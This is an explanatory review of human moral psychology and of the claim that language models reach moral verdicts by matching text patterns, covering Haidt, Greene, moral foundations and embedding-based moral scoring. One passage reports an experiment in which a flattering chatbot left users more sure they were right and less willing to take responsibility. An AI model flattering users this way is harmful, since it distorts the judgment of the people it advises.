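# Human moral judgment and the semantic-matching account of language model decisions

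## What difference is claimed between human and model moral judgment?

Moral judgment is the evaluation of an act or a person as right, wrong, good or bad. It differs from moral action, since someone can judge a lie to be wrong and tell it anyway. Psychologists who study human moral judgment point to emotion, the weighing of one value against another, and social norms, which are rules that people follow because they believe others follow them and expect them to. Since about 2020, researchers have also put moral questions to large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. The models' answers often resemble human ones, but many researchers hold that a model reaches them differently, by matching the text of a case to patterns in the text it learned from.

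Suppose a friend at work sent a client the wrong figures. Your manager will ask you about it this afternoon, and your friend wants you to say you know nothing. Should you?

On the human account, several feelings and considerations shape your answer to that request. You feel sympathy, and perhaps some irritation that she asked. You picture the manager finding out. Your loyalty to her conflicts with honesty and with the client's interest in correct figures, and you have a rough sense of what colleagues at your firm really expect of each other. Theorists disagree about the order in which these things happen. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) summarises two well-known views, both of which include emotion. In Haidt's social intuitionist model, a quick emotional intuition largely determines the judgment, and reasoning mainly justifies it afterwards. In Greene's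 dual process theory, an emotional system and a deliberative one are in tension.

According to the matching account, much less happens when a chatbot receives the same request. The model has processed an enormous number of texts, such as advice columns, forum threads and office novels, in which somebody wonders whether to cover for a friend. Your request resembles those texts, and the replies in them mostly recommend telling the truth kindly, so the model produces a similar reply. It has no friend to lose or manager to face, and on this account, no step in the process does what sympathy or loyalty does for you.

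### How a language model arrives at an answer

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of research that applies psychological tests to models, write this as

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t}; \theta)$$

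where $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it (the user's question and whatever the model has already written), and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, typically billions of numbers that training adjusts. After "Hiding a friend's mistake from your manager is", the word "wrong" might get a probability of 0.3, "risky" 0.2 and "purple" almost nothing. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. It can always take the likeliest token, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature that controls how varied the draws are. With random draws, the same model can give different answers to the same moral question on two occasions, so a researcher who asks once has seen one draw and no more.

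Inside $f$, the model represents text as embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Texts with similar uses have embeddings that lie close together, so "cover for her" and "keep quiet about it" should be near each other even though they share no words. The model's layers then revise each token's numbers based on the tokens around it, so "cover" has different numbers in a sentence about a colleague than in a sentence about a sofa.

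Training has two phases. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in books, articles and websites, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Nobody labels anything in the text as right or wrong, but the text is full of people judging each other, so a model that predicts it well has to predict their judgments too. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it on a smaller set of examples that people have annotated and on people's opinions of its replies, often with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This complicates the matching account a little. A chatbot's advice about your friend reflects both how people write about such cases and which replies the raters liked, so it may differ from the average of what people write online.

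A prompt is the text a user or researcher types into a model, and a persona prompt tells the model to answer as a described person or kind of person. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compares model verdicts with those of users of the discussion site Reddit, and prints examples of both plain and persona prompts. The plain prompt casts the model as "an impartial moral evaluator" and asks whether the main actor's behaviour is acceptable, and why. The persona version changes only the opening, which now describes a Reddit user of a stated age and gender who is active in threads about moral dilemmas. A more elaborate version gives scores between −1 and +1 for age, gender and partisanship, with a note on what the ends of each scale mean (on partisanship, −1 is left-leaning). A persona is more text in $x_{<t}$ and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so any effect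 it has comes from shifting the probabilities of what follows.

### How far the claim goes

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) set out a strong version of the contrast in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They divide human judgment into seven stages, from perceiving a situation to making a judgment that expresses the person's values, and pair each with a computational counterpart. Where a person hears a friend's voice shake, the model receives a string of characters. The counterpart of remembering earlier favours and betrayals is a set of statistical associations among embeddings, and the counterpart of emotion, motivation and goals is layers of arithmetic. The person ends with a view they may have to answer for, while the model produces a probability distribution over next tokens. They argue that post-training does not close the gap, because it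 teaches a model to behave as if it had preferences without giving it any. They say increasing a model's size does not close it either, because a larger model estimates the same kind of probabilities more finely.

Chatbots of this kind do work on tokens and produce their replies by predicting the next one. The contested claim is that a model therefore forms no picture of the situation at all. The formula above specifies the output of $f$ but not how $f$ computes it. A network trained to predict the next token could learn to predict replies about your friend from word associations alone, or it could learn to work out who is deceiving whom, why, and who is harmed, because doing so helps to predict the replies.

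*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), which studies activity inside one fairly small model, leaves three possibilities open. Training might have produced a privileged pathway for moral questions, or it might have shaped only the surface of moral text. Or the judgment might arise from representations spread across the network, none of which involves ethical vocabulary.

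Ye and colleagues read the evidence as pointing strongly to pattern matching and imitation rather than a real grasp of concepts, though they also call it an unresolved debate whether psychological tests measure anything in models beyond statistical mimicry. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar start from nearly the opposite premise in *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of 69 papers on the moral competence of models. They hold that models understand moral concepts far better than they behave, and that developers could use this untapped understanding to train better conduct, which seems to require that the understanding be real.

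### What "matching human judgment" can mean

Researchers who report that a model matches people may mean quite different things, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing those meanings.

The least demanding kind of similarity is agreement in verdicts. A verdict is the final answer to a moral question, such as a rating or a choice, without the reasons for it. If most people answer that you should not cover for your friend and the model gives the same answer, their verdicts agree. Researchers test this far more than anything else. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers. Researchers asked models for verdicts in all but one, and in 52 they scored those verdicts against a reference standard, such as the answers of a crowd or of experts. They asked for justifications in only 33.

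Agreement in pattern requires more than matching the majority verdict. If sixty out of a hundred people think covering would be unacceptable in your case and forty think it would be fine, a model that answers "unacceptable" every time matches the majority but doesn't reflect the other forty. Russo and colleagues measure this as the difference between the share of people who find an act acceptable and the share of the model's answers that do, which in the example is 0.4. They used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, and queried each of ten models as many times as there were human verdicts on the dilemma. Where nearly all the commenters agreed, the models came close. Where commenters split almost evenly, the GPT models were off by about 0.34 on average, and even the better models often repeated one dominant answer. Newer releases have since overtaken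 all ten, so the size of the gap may have changed, but the measure is still a good one.

The pattern of moral judgments also includes how judgments of different cases compare. People think it worse to hide an error that could kill a patient than to hide a typing mistake, and we can check whether a model's judgments of the two differ by a similar amount. The pattern also includes who gives which answer, and persona prompts are relevant to that.

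Humans and models agree in process when the same considerations play the same role in reaching their verdicts. Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote a paper on the subject in *Nature* with researchers from Google DeepMind, makes a related distinction between moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," May told UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham.

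Two people can reach the same moral verdict by different processes. Suppose a man has read ten thousand advice columns and noticed that letters containing "hide", "mistake" and "manager" get the answer "be honest". He gives you that answer without considering your friend or the client. You reach the same answer because the client would be relying on wrong figures. The two of you will agree here and in hundreds of similar cases. But suppose your friend's mistake was giving the caterers the wrong date for the manager's surprise party, and she asks you to hide it from the manager while she fixes it. The familiar words are all there, but the reason for honesty is gone, so you agree to keep quiet while the man still tells you to be honest. Until a case like this came up, nobody could tell from your answers that the two of you were reasoning differently.

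May and the other *Nature* authors want tests of this sort, in which an examiner varies many features of a case, some morally relevant and some not, and records which ones change the model's answer. For a lie to one's spouse, the examiner might vary whether it conceals a surprise party, which can excuse it, and whether it is told on a Monday, which makes no moral difference. Some newer models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for moral reasoning, presents these traces as a way to study how a model reaches a decision, but notes that they are only partly transparent.

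May cares how a model reaches its answers, even when they are good, because competence would be the best evidence that the model will keep performing well at scale. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that even when every answer is accurate, a user who receives a finished judgment skips the work of evaluation that makes a judgment worth holding. A model that kept getting unfamiliar cases right for the right reasons would largely address May's concern but do little to address theirs.

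### Advice and simulated respondents

People already bring cases like the one about the wrong figures to chatbots. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, about 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Ethics was one of nine categories, though a question about covering for a friend could just as easily be classed under career or relationships. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) examined 68,000 prompts from public collections and found that people increasingly used models as authorities on subjective personal questions between 2023 and 2026. Some of these users let models make normative judgments for them, and others let models make whole decisions. The researchers also analysed the chat histories of 52 volunteers,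 who were often unaware that they were using models this way.

When asked in the abstract, most people say they would rather not take ethical advice from a computer. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* describes a Wharton business school study in which attitudes changed once people saw how good the advice could be. This makes it more important to distinguish a good answer from a well-founded one, since someone who reads a single reply sees only the answer. Russo and colleagues add that people presumably want advice most in the grey areas where others disagree, which is where the models in their study differed most from the human spread of opinion.

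Advice also changes the person who takes it. Schneier's *AI Chatbots and Trust* quotes a report of an experiment in which one exchange with a flattering chatbot left participants less willing to take responsibility for their behaviour and more convinced that they were in the right. Someone leaning towards lying to the manager might firmly decide to do it after such a conversation. When an AI agent acts in a person's place instead of advising them, there may be nobody to catch a bad judgment before it takes effect.

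Social scientists also use models as stand-ins for people in surveys and experiments, a practice called "silicon sampling". They do so because of its low cost and scale, and because it supplies data on questions where human answers are hard to get. A pollster who wants to know how many employees would cover for a friend needs the model's answers to follow the same pattern as human answers, including on questions that nobody has yet put to real employees, but the model need not reach its answers the way people do. A psychologist who hopes to learn from simulated answers how people judge needs the process to match as well. Ye and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how well the practice works. Some find that careful prompts, calibration and further training bring a model's spread of opinions close to that of a human group. Others find that the simulated groups leave some people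 out, misrepresent others, and understate the differences among those who remain.

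## How do people reach moral judgments?

Psychologists disagree about how people reach moral judgments, so a researcher who asks whether a language model judges as people do has to choose among several theories. For decades, the leading theory was that people reason their way to a verdict. Its best-known advocate, the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, gave people moral dilemmas. In the most famous one, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that may save his dying wife. Kohlberg cared less about people's verdicts than about the grounds they gave, which he sorted into six stages. A child at the first stage might say that Heinz shouldn't steal the drug because he would go to prison. Someone at a middle stage might say that a good husband would steal it, or that society depends on people obeying the law. At the last stages, people appeal to principles, such as the priority of life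 over property. Kohlberg accepted that feelings such as sympathy enter into these decisions, but he thought that conscious reasoning settled them.

Later researchers in this tradition, such as Elliot Turiel, asked children whether an act would still be wrong if there were no rule against it. Even young children treated rules against hurting others as binding everywhere and rules about things like manners as local and changeable, so they evidently grasp more than a list of forbidden acts.

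In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed that people usually reach a moral verdict first and then produce reasons for it.

### Intuition first, reasons afterwards

Haidt's alternative is the social intuitionist model. By a moral intuition he means a judgment that appears in the mind suddenly, with a feeling of liking or disliking attached, and without any awareness of the steps that led to it. Moral reasoning is conscious and effortful, and it goes in steps. Suppose you hear over lunch that a colleague, Dana, lied to the manager to protect a friend who had sent a client the wrong figures. On Haidt's account, four things typically happen:

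1. You feel a flash of disapproval, and with it comes the verdict that Dana did wrong.
2. Somebody asks why, and you look for arguments that support the verdict you already have.
3. You put these arguments to the others at the table. Haidt thinks that moral arguments rarely persuade anyone, and that those which do work by setting off a new intuition in the listener. You might, for instance, get the others to picture the client relying on the figures.
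4. The others' verdicts also pull on yours directly. If everyone you like at the table thinks Dana behaved well, you may start to think so too, without hearing any argument for it.

Haidt allows for two less common ways of reaching a moral judgment. People sometimes reason their way to a judgment that overrides their first reaction, mostly when that reaction was weak and they have attention to spare. They also sometimes imagine themselves in another person's position, which can trigger a second, competing intuition. But he expects both to happen much less often than people think. People tend to defend their first reaction as a lawyer defends a client, even though they believe they are weighing the evidence.

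Haidt's model describes how people judge, and he does not recommend it as a way of judging well. He notes that following intuitions can have disastrous results in public policy. He also offered the model as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact, because much of his evidence came from research on other kinds of judgment. Some of the evidence did concern morality. In 1993 he and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive acts that hurt nobody, such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants agreed that nobody was hurt but still usually called the acts wrong. How much it would bother them to watch the acts predicted their verdicts better than what they said about harm.

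Haidt lists pattern matching as a feature of intuition and symbol manipulation as a feature of reasoning. If he is right, much everyday human moral judgment is a kind of matching, so matching patterns would not by itself set a language model apart from people. The difference would have to be in what each matches and in the feeling that comes with a match in people.

### Can people judge without reasons?

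Haidt's most famous evidence is a story about Julie and Mark, a college-age brother and sister who decide on holiday to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, presented the story to about thirty students at the University of Virginia, and an interviewer then argued with those who condemned it. The interviewer answered objections about inbreeding by pointing to the contraception, and objections about emotional damage by pointing out that there was none in the story. The share of students who said the act was fine rose from 20% to 32%. The other 68% still condemned it, and many ended up saying that they couldn't explain why but just knew it was wrong. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding. If the students' verdicts had depended on the reasons they gave, rebutting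 those reasons should have changed their minds.

The main objection is that the students had good reasons, but the interviewer made it awkward to state them. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students how believable they found parts of the story, on a scale from 0 to 100. The claim that the couple would keep the secret scored 83, but the claim that their relationship would not suffer scored 25, and the claim that nobody would be harmed scored 20. Someone who doesn't believe the act was harmless has an ordinary reason to condemn it.

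Royzman and colleagues then ran their own version of the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved of the act. Fifteen of these said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the contradiction, most explained that they had felt pressed to answer as if no harm had occurred, or had assumed they were supposed to.

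In a third study, with 53 students, the researchers excluded anyone who doubted that the act was harmless or who thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even when nobody suffers. That left 14 people with no apparent reason to object. Four of them had condemned the act, and after a further interview only one still condemned it without being able to reconcile this with his other answers. That is about 2% of the 53 students, far below 68%.

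McHugh, McGann and colleagues replied in *Reasons or rationalizations* that agreeing with a reason is different from having used it. They imagine a man who turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. His friend adds that the beach will be crowded anyway because of a surfing competition, and the man says "Yeah exactly!" He agrees with the second reason, but it played no part in his decision.

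In their first experiment, 110 people read about Julie and Mark, and 20 finally chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". When the team applied Royzman's rule and removed everyone who agreed with a reason, 14 people remained and none was dumbfounded. When they instead removed only people who agreed with a reason and had also given it in their own words when asked to explain their verdict soon after reading the story, 52 people remained and eight (15%) were dumbfounded. Of the 22 participants who ended up seeing nothing wrong with the act, 12 had agreed with a principle that should have led them to condemn it. Agreeing with a principle therefore doesn't determine a person's verdict, which gives some support to the looser rule.

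Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but much less common than the original study suggested. The dispute also shows how hard it is to infer the process behind a verdict from the reasons people state. People may not state the reasons they have, as with Royzman's students, or may accept a reason they never used, as McHugh's swimmer does.

*Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains moral dumbfounding by how people learn to judge. They learn to sort acts into right and wrong through repeated practice, often without putting anything into words. For example, if a colleague repeats something he was told in confidence, you might change the subject and tell him less in future. You have then treated his gossip as wrong without stating a rule. People seldom discuss taboos such as incest, so they get practice in condemning them but very little in explaining why they are wrong. On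 this view, dumbfounding should also occur outside taboo topics and outside the West. All the evidence came from Western samples until the team ran studies in China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa.

### Moral Foundations Theory

In 2004, Haidt and Craig Joseph offered an explanation of where moral intuitions come from and why they differ between people, which became Moral Foundations Theory. They proposed that evolution prepared people to care about several kinds of thing, each linked to a problem our ancestors kept facing. Upbringing and culture then affect how strongly a person feels each concern and what triggers it. The standard list has five foundations, and the table applies them to Dana's lie.

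| Foundation | Problem behind it | What it picks out in Dana's lie |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting children and others who are vulnerable | The client may lose money, and the friend may lose her job |
| Fairness | Gaining from cooperation with partners | The friend escapes blame, which may fall on someone innocent |
| Loyalty | Keeping a group together against rivals | Dana stood by her friend and let down the firm |
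| Authority | Keeping a hierarchy stable | Dana deceived the person in charge of her work |
| Sanctity (also called purity) | Avoiding parasites and contamination | Little, unless you feel that lying degrades the liar |

Care and loyalty each give reasons on both sides here, so listing the foundations doesn't produce a verdict. Two people could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about Dana, because one feels more strongly about standing by a friend and the other about not deceiving a manager.

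The theory's founders always allowed for additions to the list. To qualify, a concern should be common when people judge others, trigger automatic feelings, appear across cultures, show signs that people are innately prepared for it, and fit an existing evolutionary explanation. Haidt later proposed adding liberty, a concern about people who dominate or oppress others. This concern would count in Dana's favour if the manager was a bully.

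In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues divide fairness into equality, the concern that people get the same treatment and the same shares, and proportionality, the concern that they get what their effort, merit or guilt deserves. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes most of the people psychologists have studied.) If six colleagues divide a bonus, equality favours equal shares, while proportionality favours a larger share for whoever did more of the work. A person can score high on both, for example by wanting pay to follow merit while also wanting less inequality in society.

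### How the questionnaire works

Most research on the theory uses the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which measures how much a respondent relies on each of the original five foundations. It has 30 scored items, six per foundation. In half of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone was harmed, is when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the other half, they rate how strongly they agree with a statement, such as that all children need to learn respect for authority.

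Each answer is worth 0 to 5 points, and the six answers for a foundation add up to a score between 0 and 30. Someone who answers the care items with 5, 4, 4, 3, 5 and 3 has a care score of 24. Two extra items help identify people who aren't paying attention and don't count towards any score. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008), the scoring sheet, gives the average scores for politically moderate Americans as 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity.

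The theory's best-known finding is about politics. *When morality opposes justice* (Haidt and Graham, 2007) proposed that American liberals value virtues based on care and fairness, while conservatives value virtues based on all five foundations. By their count, fairness makes up half of morality for liberals and a fifth of it for conservatives. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) tested the idea in four studies. Liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the other three foundations, and conservatives endorsed all five more evenly. Other researchers have found the same pattern many times since.

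### Doubts about the questionnaire

If there are five moral foundations, people's answers should form five clusters. For example, people who score high on one loyalty item should tend to score high on the other loyalty items. Atari and colleagues report that five clusters fit the data better than one or two. But the fit is well below the usual standards, and items for the same foundation often correlate weakly with each other, especially outside the West.

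The questionnaire's two halves may account for part of this. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) analysed answers from 464,229 people and found that their statistical model fit much better once it allowed for the difference between relevance items and agreement items. Some of the variation in people's scores therefore comes from how they respond to a type of question rather than from their morals.

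Comparing countries is harder still, because a loyalty score of 20 in Iran means the same as a 20 in the United States only if people in both places understand the items and use the scale in the same way. In earlier work, Atari and two colleagues found that Iranians and Americans did not. Other researchers reached a similar conclusion about a 20-item version of the questionnaire in 27 countries.

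The theorists responded with a new questionnaire, the MFQ-2. It has 36 items covering six foundations (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity), and they developed it with people from 25 populations, who answered in their own languages. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) describes the stage that involved 3,902 people in 19 nations. The reliability coefficients, which measure how closely answers to the items for each foundation correlate, ranged from 0.73 to 0.95, above the usual minimum of 0.70. Purity differed most across cultures, with stronger support in less WEIRD societies. Atari and colleagues also found that the MFQ-2 predicts other measures better than the original does. These results resolve much of the statistical criticism.

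A remaining complaint is that both questionnaires rely on people's descriptions of their own morality. If moral judgments come from intuitions whose workings people cannot observe, those descriptions may be inaccurate. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2025), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, asked people to judge particular acts instead. They used short descriptions of 74 wrongful acts, each violating one foundation. A respondent might compare a man who lies about how many days he has taken off work (fairness) with a man who punishes his dog by leaving it out in the rain (care), and say which is worse. Nearly 4,000 people in Britain and the United States each made six such comparisons.

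From these choices, the researchers estimated the severity $\alpha_j$ of each violation $j$. The larger the difference in severity between two violations, the more likely people are to pick the more severe one as worse. They then divided each severity into two parts:

$$\alpha_j = \mu_{f(j)} + \nu_j$$

Here $\mu_{f(j)}$ is the average severity of violations of the foundation that $j$ belongs to, and $\nu_j$ is how far violation $j$ lies above or below that average. For the dog left in the rain, $\mu$ is the average for all care violations, and $\nu$ is how much more or less severe leaving the dog there is. The foundation averages $\mu$ accounted for 38% of the variation in $\alpha$ in Britain and 31% in the United States, so the foundations explained less than half of what people find worse.

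The political differences were also modest. Very liberal and very conservative respondents gave different weight to care, authority and loyalty, in the direction the theory predicts, but their rankings of the violations were strongly correlated. When Blumenau and Lauderdale had other Americans compare statements from the MFQ in the same way, the two groups' rankings had much less in common. Liberals and conservatives seem to disagree more about how to describe their morality than about which acts are worse. Frimer, Biesanz and colleagues (2013), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Common Moral Foundations*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They had 100 experts rate the effect of 40 influential people on each foundation, then compared how liberals and conservatives judged those people.

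MFQ scores predict people's positions on issues in the American culture wars even after researchers control for ideology and religious attendance. The comparison method is limited because nobody can draw a representative sample of all possible wrongs. Respondents rated the sanctity violations about as severe as care violations, but the sanctity violations may have been extreme examples. The direction of influence between politics and moral attitudes is also in doubt, since Blumenau and Lauderdale cite evidence that changes in people's politics predict later changes in their moral attitudes, and not the reverse. On balance, the MFQ measures some of how people present their moral outlook, but it is a weak guide to their verdicts on particular acts. A language model that produces human-like MFQ scores may still judge particular cases quite differently from people.

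### When deliberation competes with intuition

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, agrees with Haidt that quick emotional responses drive many moral judgments, but he thinks deliberation plays a larger part. His theory grew out of two dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one, you can pull a switch to send it down another track, where it will kill one person, and most people approve. In the other, you can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people reject this, although it would also kill one person to save five.

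Greene's dual-process theory attributes the difference to two processes that operate in both cases. One is an automatic emotional response, which is strong at the thought of pushing someone to his death and faint at the thought of pulling a switch. The other is a slower comparison of five deaths with one. The emotional response interferes little with this comparison in the switch case but usually prevails in the footbridge case, where people who approve of pushing have overridden it.

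In Haidt's model, people usually reach a moral verdict first and then use reasoning to defend it. Greene's model holds that reasoning can also favor a different verdict from the one emotion supports, and sometimes override it. His model therefore predicts that keeping people mentally busy should interfere with verdicts based on counting lives, but not with those based on an emotional reaction. In a 2008 experiment, Greene and colleagues had people watch for digits on a screen while they considered moral dilemmas. The extra task slowed people down when they approved of sacrificing someone to save others, but not when they rejected it.

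The two theories are closer than they first appear. Haidt called his model fully compatible with dual-process theories, and he expected people to use reasoning when their intuitions conflict. In *Our multi-system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) describe the research on intuition as a challenge to Kohlberg's tradition and set out to describe several systems that contribute to moral judgment. McHugh and colleagues observe in *Just wrong?* that giving both intuition and reason a role has eased the old dispute between them, though dual-process theorists have said little about dumbfounding. Critics also complain that trolley cases are too artificial to reveal much about ordinary decisions, but people's answers to such dilemmas have predicted how they behaved in a laboratory game with real money at stake.

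### Rules, harm and cooperation

Neither theory explains how the quick response gets its content. Before you can disapprove of Dana's lie, your mind has to register that she knew the truth and meant the manager to believe something else, and that the client stood to lose. John Mikhail, Marc Hauser and others propose that people do this with a universal moral grammar, an innate set of unconscious rules somewhat like the grammar of a language. A speaker can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks. Similarly, people tend to think it worse to harm someone as a means to an end than to cause the same harm as a side effect, but many cannot identify this difference as the reason for their judgment.

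However, people can state some of the rules they apply. *Moral judgment as information processing* (2015), a review of the field, describes an experiment on three principles that people apply to harmful acts. A majority failed to justify their verdicts for only one of the three, and for another as few as 19% failed. The review also suggests why stories like Julie and Mark's produce so much dumbfounding. People feel disgust at the mere fact that someone broke a norm, while their anger depends on what the person intended, and they find anger easier to justify.

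Moral grammar comes closest of these theories to what we can call structured evaluation, in which a person works out who did what to whom, why and with what result, and bases the verdict on that. Good evidence shows that people respond to intention and causation. It is much harder to show that the rules are innate, since children could also learn them from how adults praise and blame.

Kurt Gray, another psychologist, accepts that people judge by intuition but rejects the idea of separate moral foundations. In his view, people compare an act with a single template, in which someone intentionally hurts a vulnerable victim, and the closer the fit, the worse the act seems. His account also covers supposedly victimless wrongs, because in experiments by Gray and two colleagues, people perceived harm even in acts such as smearing a Bible with excrement.

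In *Assumptions of Vulnerability*, Gray and co-authors explain political disagreement in the same way, arguing that liberals and conservatives both judge by harm but differ over who is vulnerable to it. PsyPost's summary of the findings, *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, reports that both sides consider marginalised groups and the environment most at risk, but liberals see a far wider gap in vulnerability between these and the powerful. Conservatives rate the powerful and the divine as more vulnerable to harm than liberals do.

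It remains unclear whether perceived harm leads to the verdict or follows from it. Royzman and colleagues, whose results otherwise favour Gray, concede that people may infer that an act is harmful because they have already judged it wrong. Perceived harm would then be one of the after-the-fact reasons that Haidt describes. McHugh and colleagues tested whether people who condemned Julie and Mark applied the harm principle to other cases. Few of them offered the principle themselves, agreed with it and applied it consistently.

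Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality as cooperation holds that the function of moral rules is to solve problems of cooperation that game theorists have identified. The seven solutions are helping family, loyalty to one's group, returning favours, bravery, deference to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property. If the theory is correct, people everywhere should count these as good. In 2019, Curry and two colleagues searched ethnographic records of 60 societies and found almost no exceptions.

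Curry's list overlaps with the moral foundations on loyalty, authority and fairness, but it separates family from group and leaves out purity. His theory mainly predicts which acts people will approve of, so it is compatible with either Haidt's or Greene's account of how they reach those judgments.

### What is settled

People evaluate others quickly and with feeling. Haidt cites experiments in which emotional processing began within a quarter of a second of a person seeing a word or a face. Researchers dispute whether the feeling causes the moral verdict. In the third study by Royzman and colleagues, students who felt more disgust were more likely to condemn Julie and Mark, but that link faded once the researchers accounted for whether the students believed the relationship would survive unharmed. Experiments that induce disgust before a moral question have found small effects at best.

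Theorists agree that people can weigh one value against another, but disagree about how often people do this before reaching a verdict rather than afterwards. They also disagree about what people weigh, which might be five or six moral foundations, estimates of harm, or the demands of several kinds of cooperation.

Other people's opinions clearly affect moral judgment, and societies differ in what they condemn, although questionnaires measure those differences imperfectly. In one experiment Haidt describes, people who expected to discuss an issue with a partner shifted their first stated opinion towards the partner's before the conversation began. Some of that shift may be politeness. Haidt believes that in many cases the private judgment changes too, but an experimenter who hears only the stated opinion cannot easily tell whether it has.

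## What does it mean to say that a model decides by semantic matching?

In 2019, Sophie Jentzsch, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues built the Moral Choice Machine, a program that answered moral questions by semantic matching in the literal sense. It used a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a whole sentence into one embedding, to convert a question such as "Should I kill people?" into 512 numbers. It did the same with the answers "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not", then calculated which answer's embedding was closer to the question's.

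The measure of closeness was cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, give the score as

$$\text{bias}(q, a, b) = \cos(a, q) - \cos(b, q)$$

where $q$ is the question, $a$ is "yes" and $b$ is "no". A positive score means yes.

Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, with "yes" at (1, 0), "no" at (0, 1) and the question at (0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so each cosine is a dot product, in which you multiply matching entries and add the results. The score is the question's cosine with "yes" minus its cosine with "no", or 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the answer is no. If a slight rewording moves the question's embedding to (0.62, 0.785), the score becomes about −0.165 and the answer is still no.

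The score can change by at most the distance the question's embedding moves multiplied by the distance between the embeddings of the two answers. The answers are about 1.41 apart here, so raising the score from −0.2 to zero would require moving the question by at least 0.14. The rewording moved it by 0.025. An edit that barely shifts the embedding can't reverse a clear verdict, even if it completely changes the meaning for a human reader.

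The real program averaged its scores over ten ways of asking, such as "Is it okay to" and "Is it polite to". It gave "kill time" a score of 0.009 and "kill people" −0.047, so the scores depended on more than the verb. But "eat animal products" scored −0.061, worse than "kill people", and "torture prisoners" scored slightly above zero, at 0.003.

Adding kind words could also reverse a verdict. "Harm people" scored −0.058 and "harm good people" scored −0.035, while describing the people as "good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny" raised the score to 0.019. This is probably because the encoder in these experiments started by averaging the word vectors, so each pleasant adjective pulled the average towards "yes" even though it described the people being harmed.

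### The moral direction and Delphi

The next version dropped the answer sentences. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into question templates, computed the embeddings with BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and found the direction along which they differed most. This "moral direction" accounted for only about a quarter of the variation, but a phrase's position along it correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 people in a controlled study and at 0.79 with those of 234 people online.

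They also tried it on 966 pairs of sentences that differed by a few words or an added justification. In one pair, the narrator hides because he is playing hide and seek in one sentence, and because a woman is angry that he cheated on her in the other. The direction picked the more acceptable sentence 84% of the time, so embedding similarity can catch many small edits. However, it worked only with well-chosen verbs; with randomly picked verbs, the correlation with human answers was moderate at best and sometimes absent.

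Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, repeated the exercise in English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese. When they averaged a model's word vectors, the scores were often unrelated to human answers. After further training to represent whole sentences, the models produced scores that had correlations of between 0.74 and 0.86 with human answers. The models still depended heavily on individual words and had trouble with negation.

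Similarity in general meaning also differs from moral similarity. *Morality is Non-Binary* (2024) compared tweets that people had labelled with moral foundations. An ordinary sentence encoder produced no meaningful pattern of similarity among the labels, while an encoder trained on the labels grouped tweets with the same label together.

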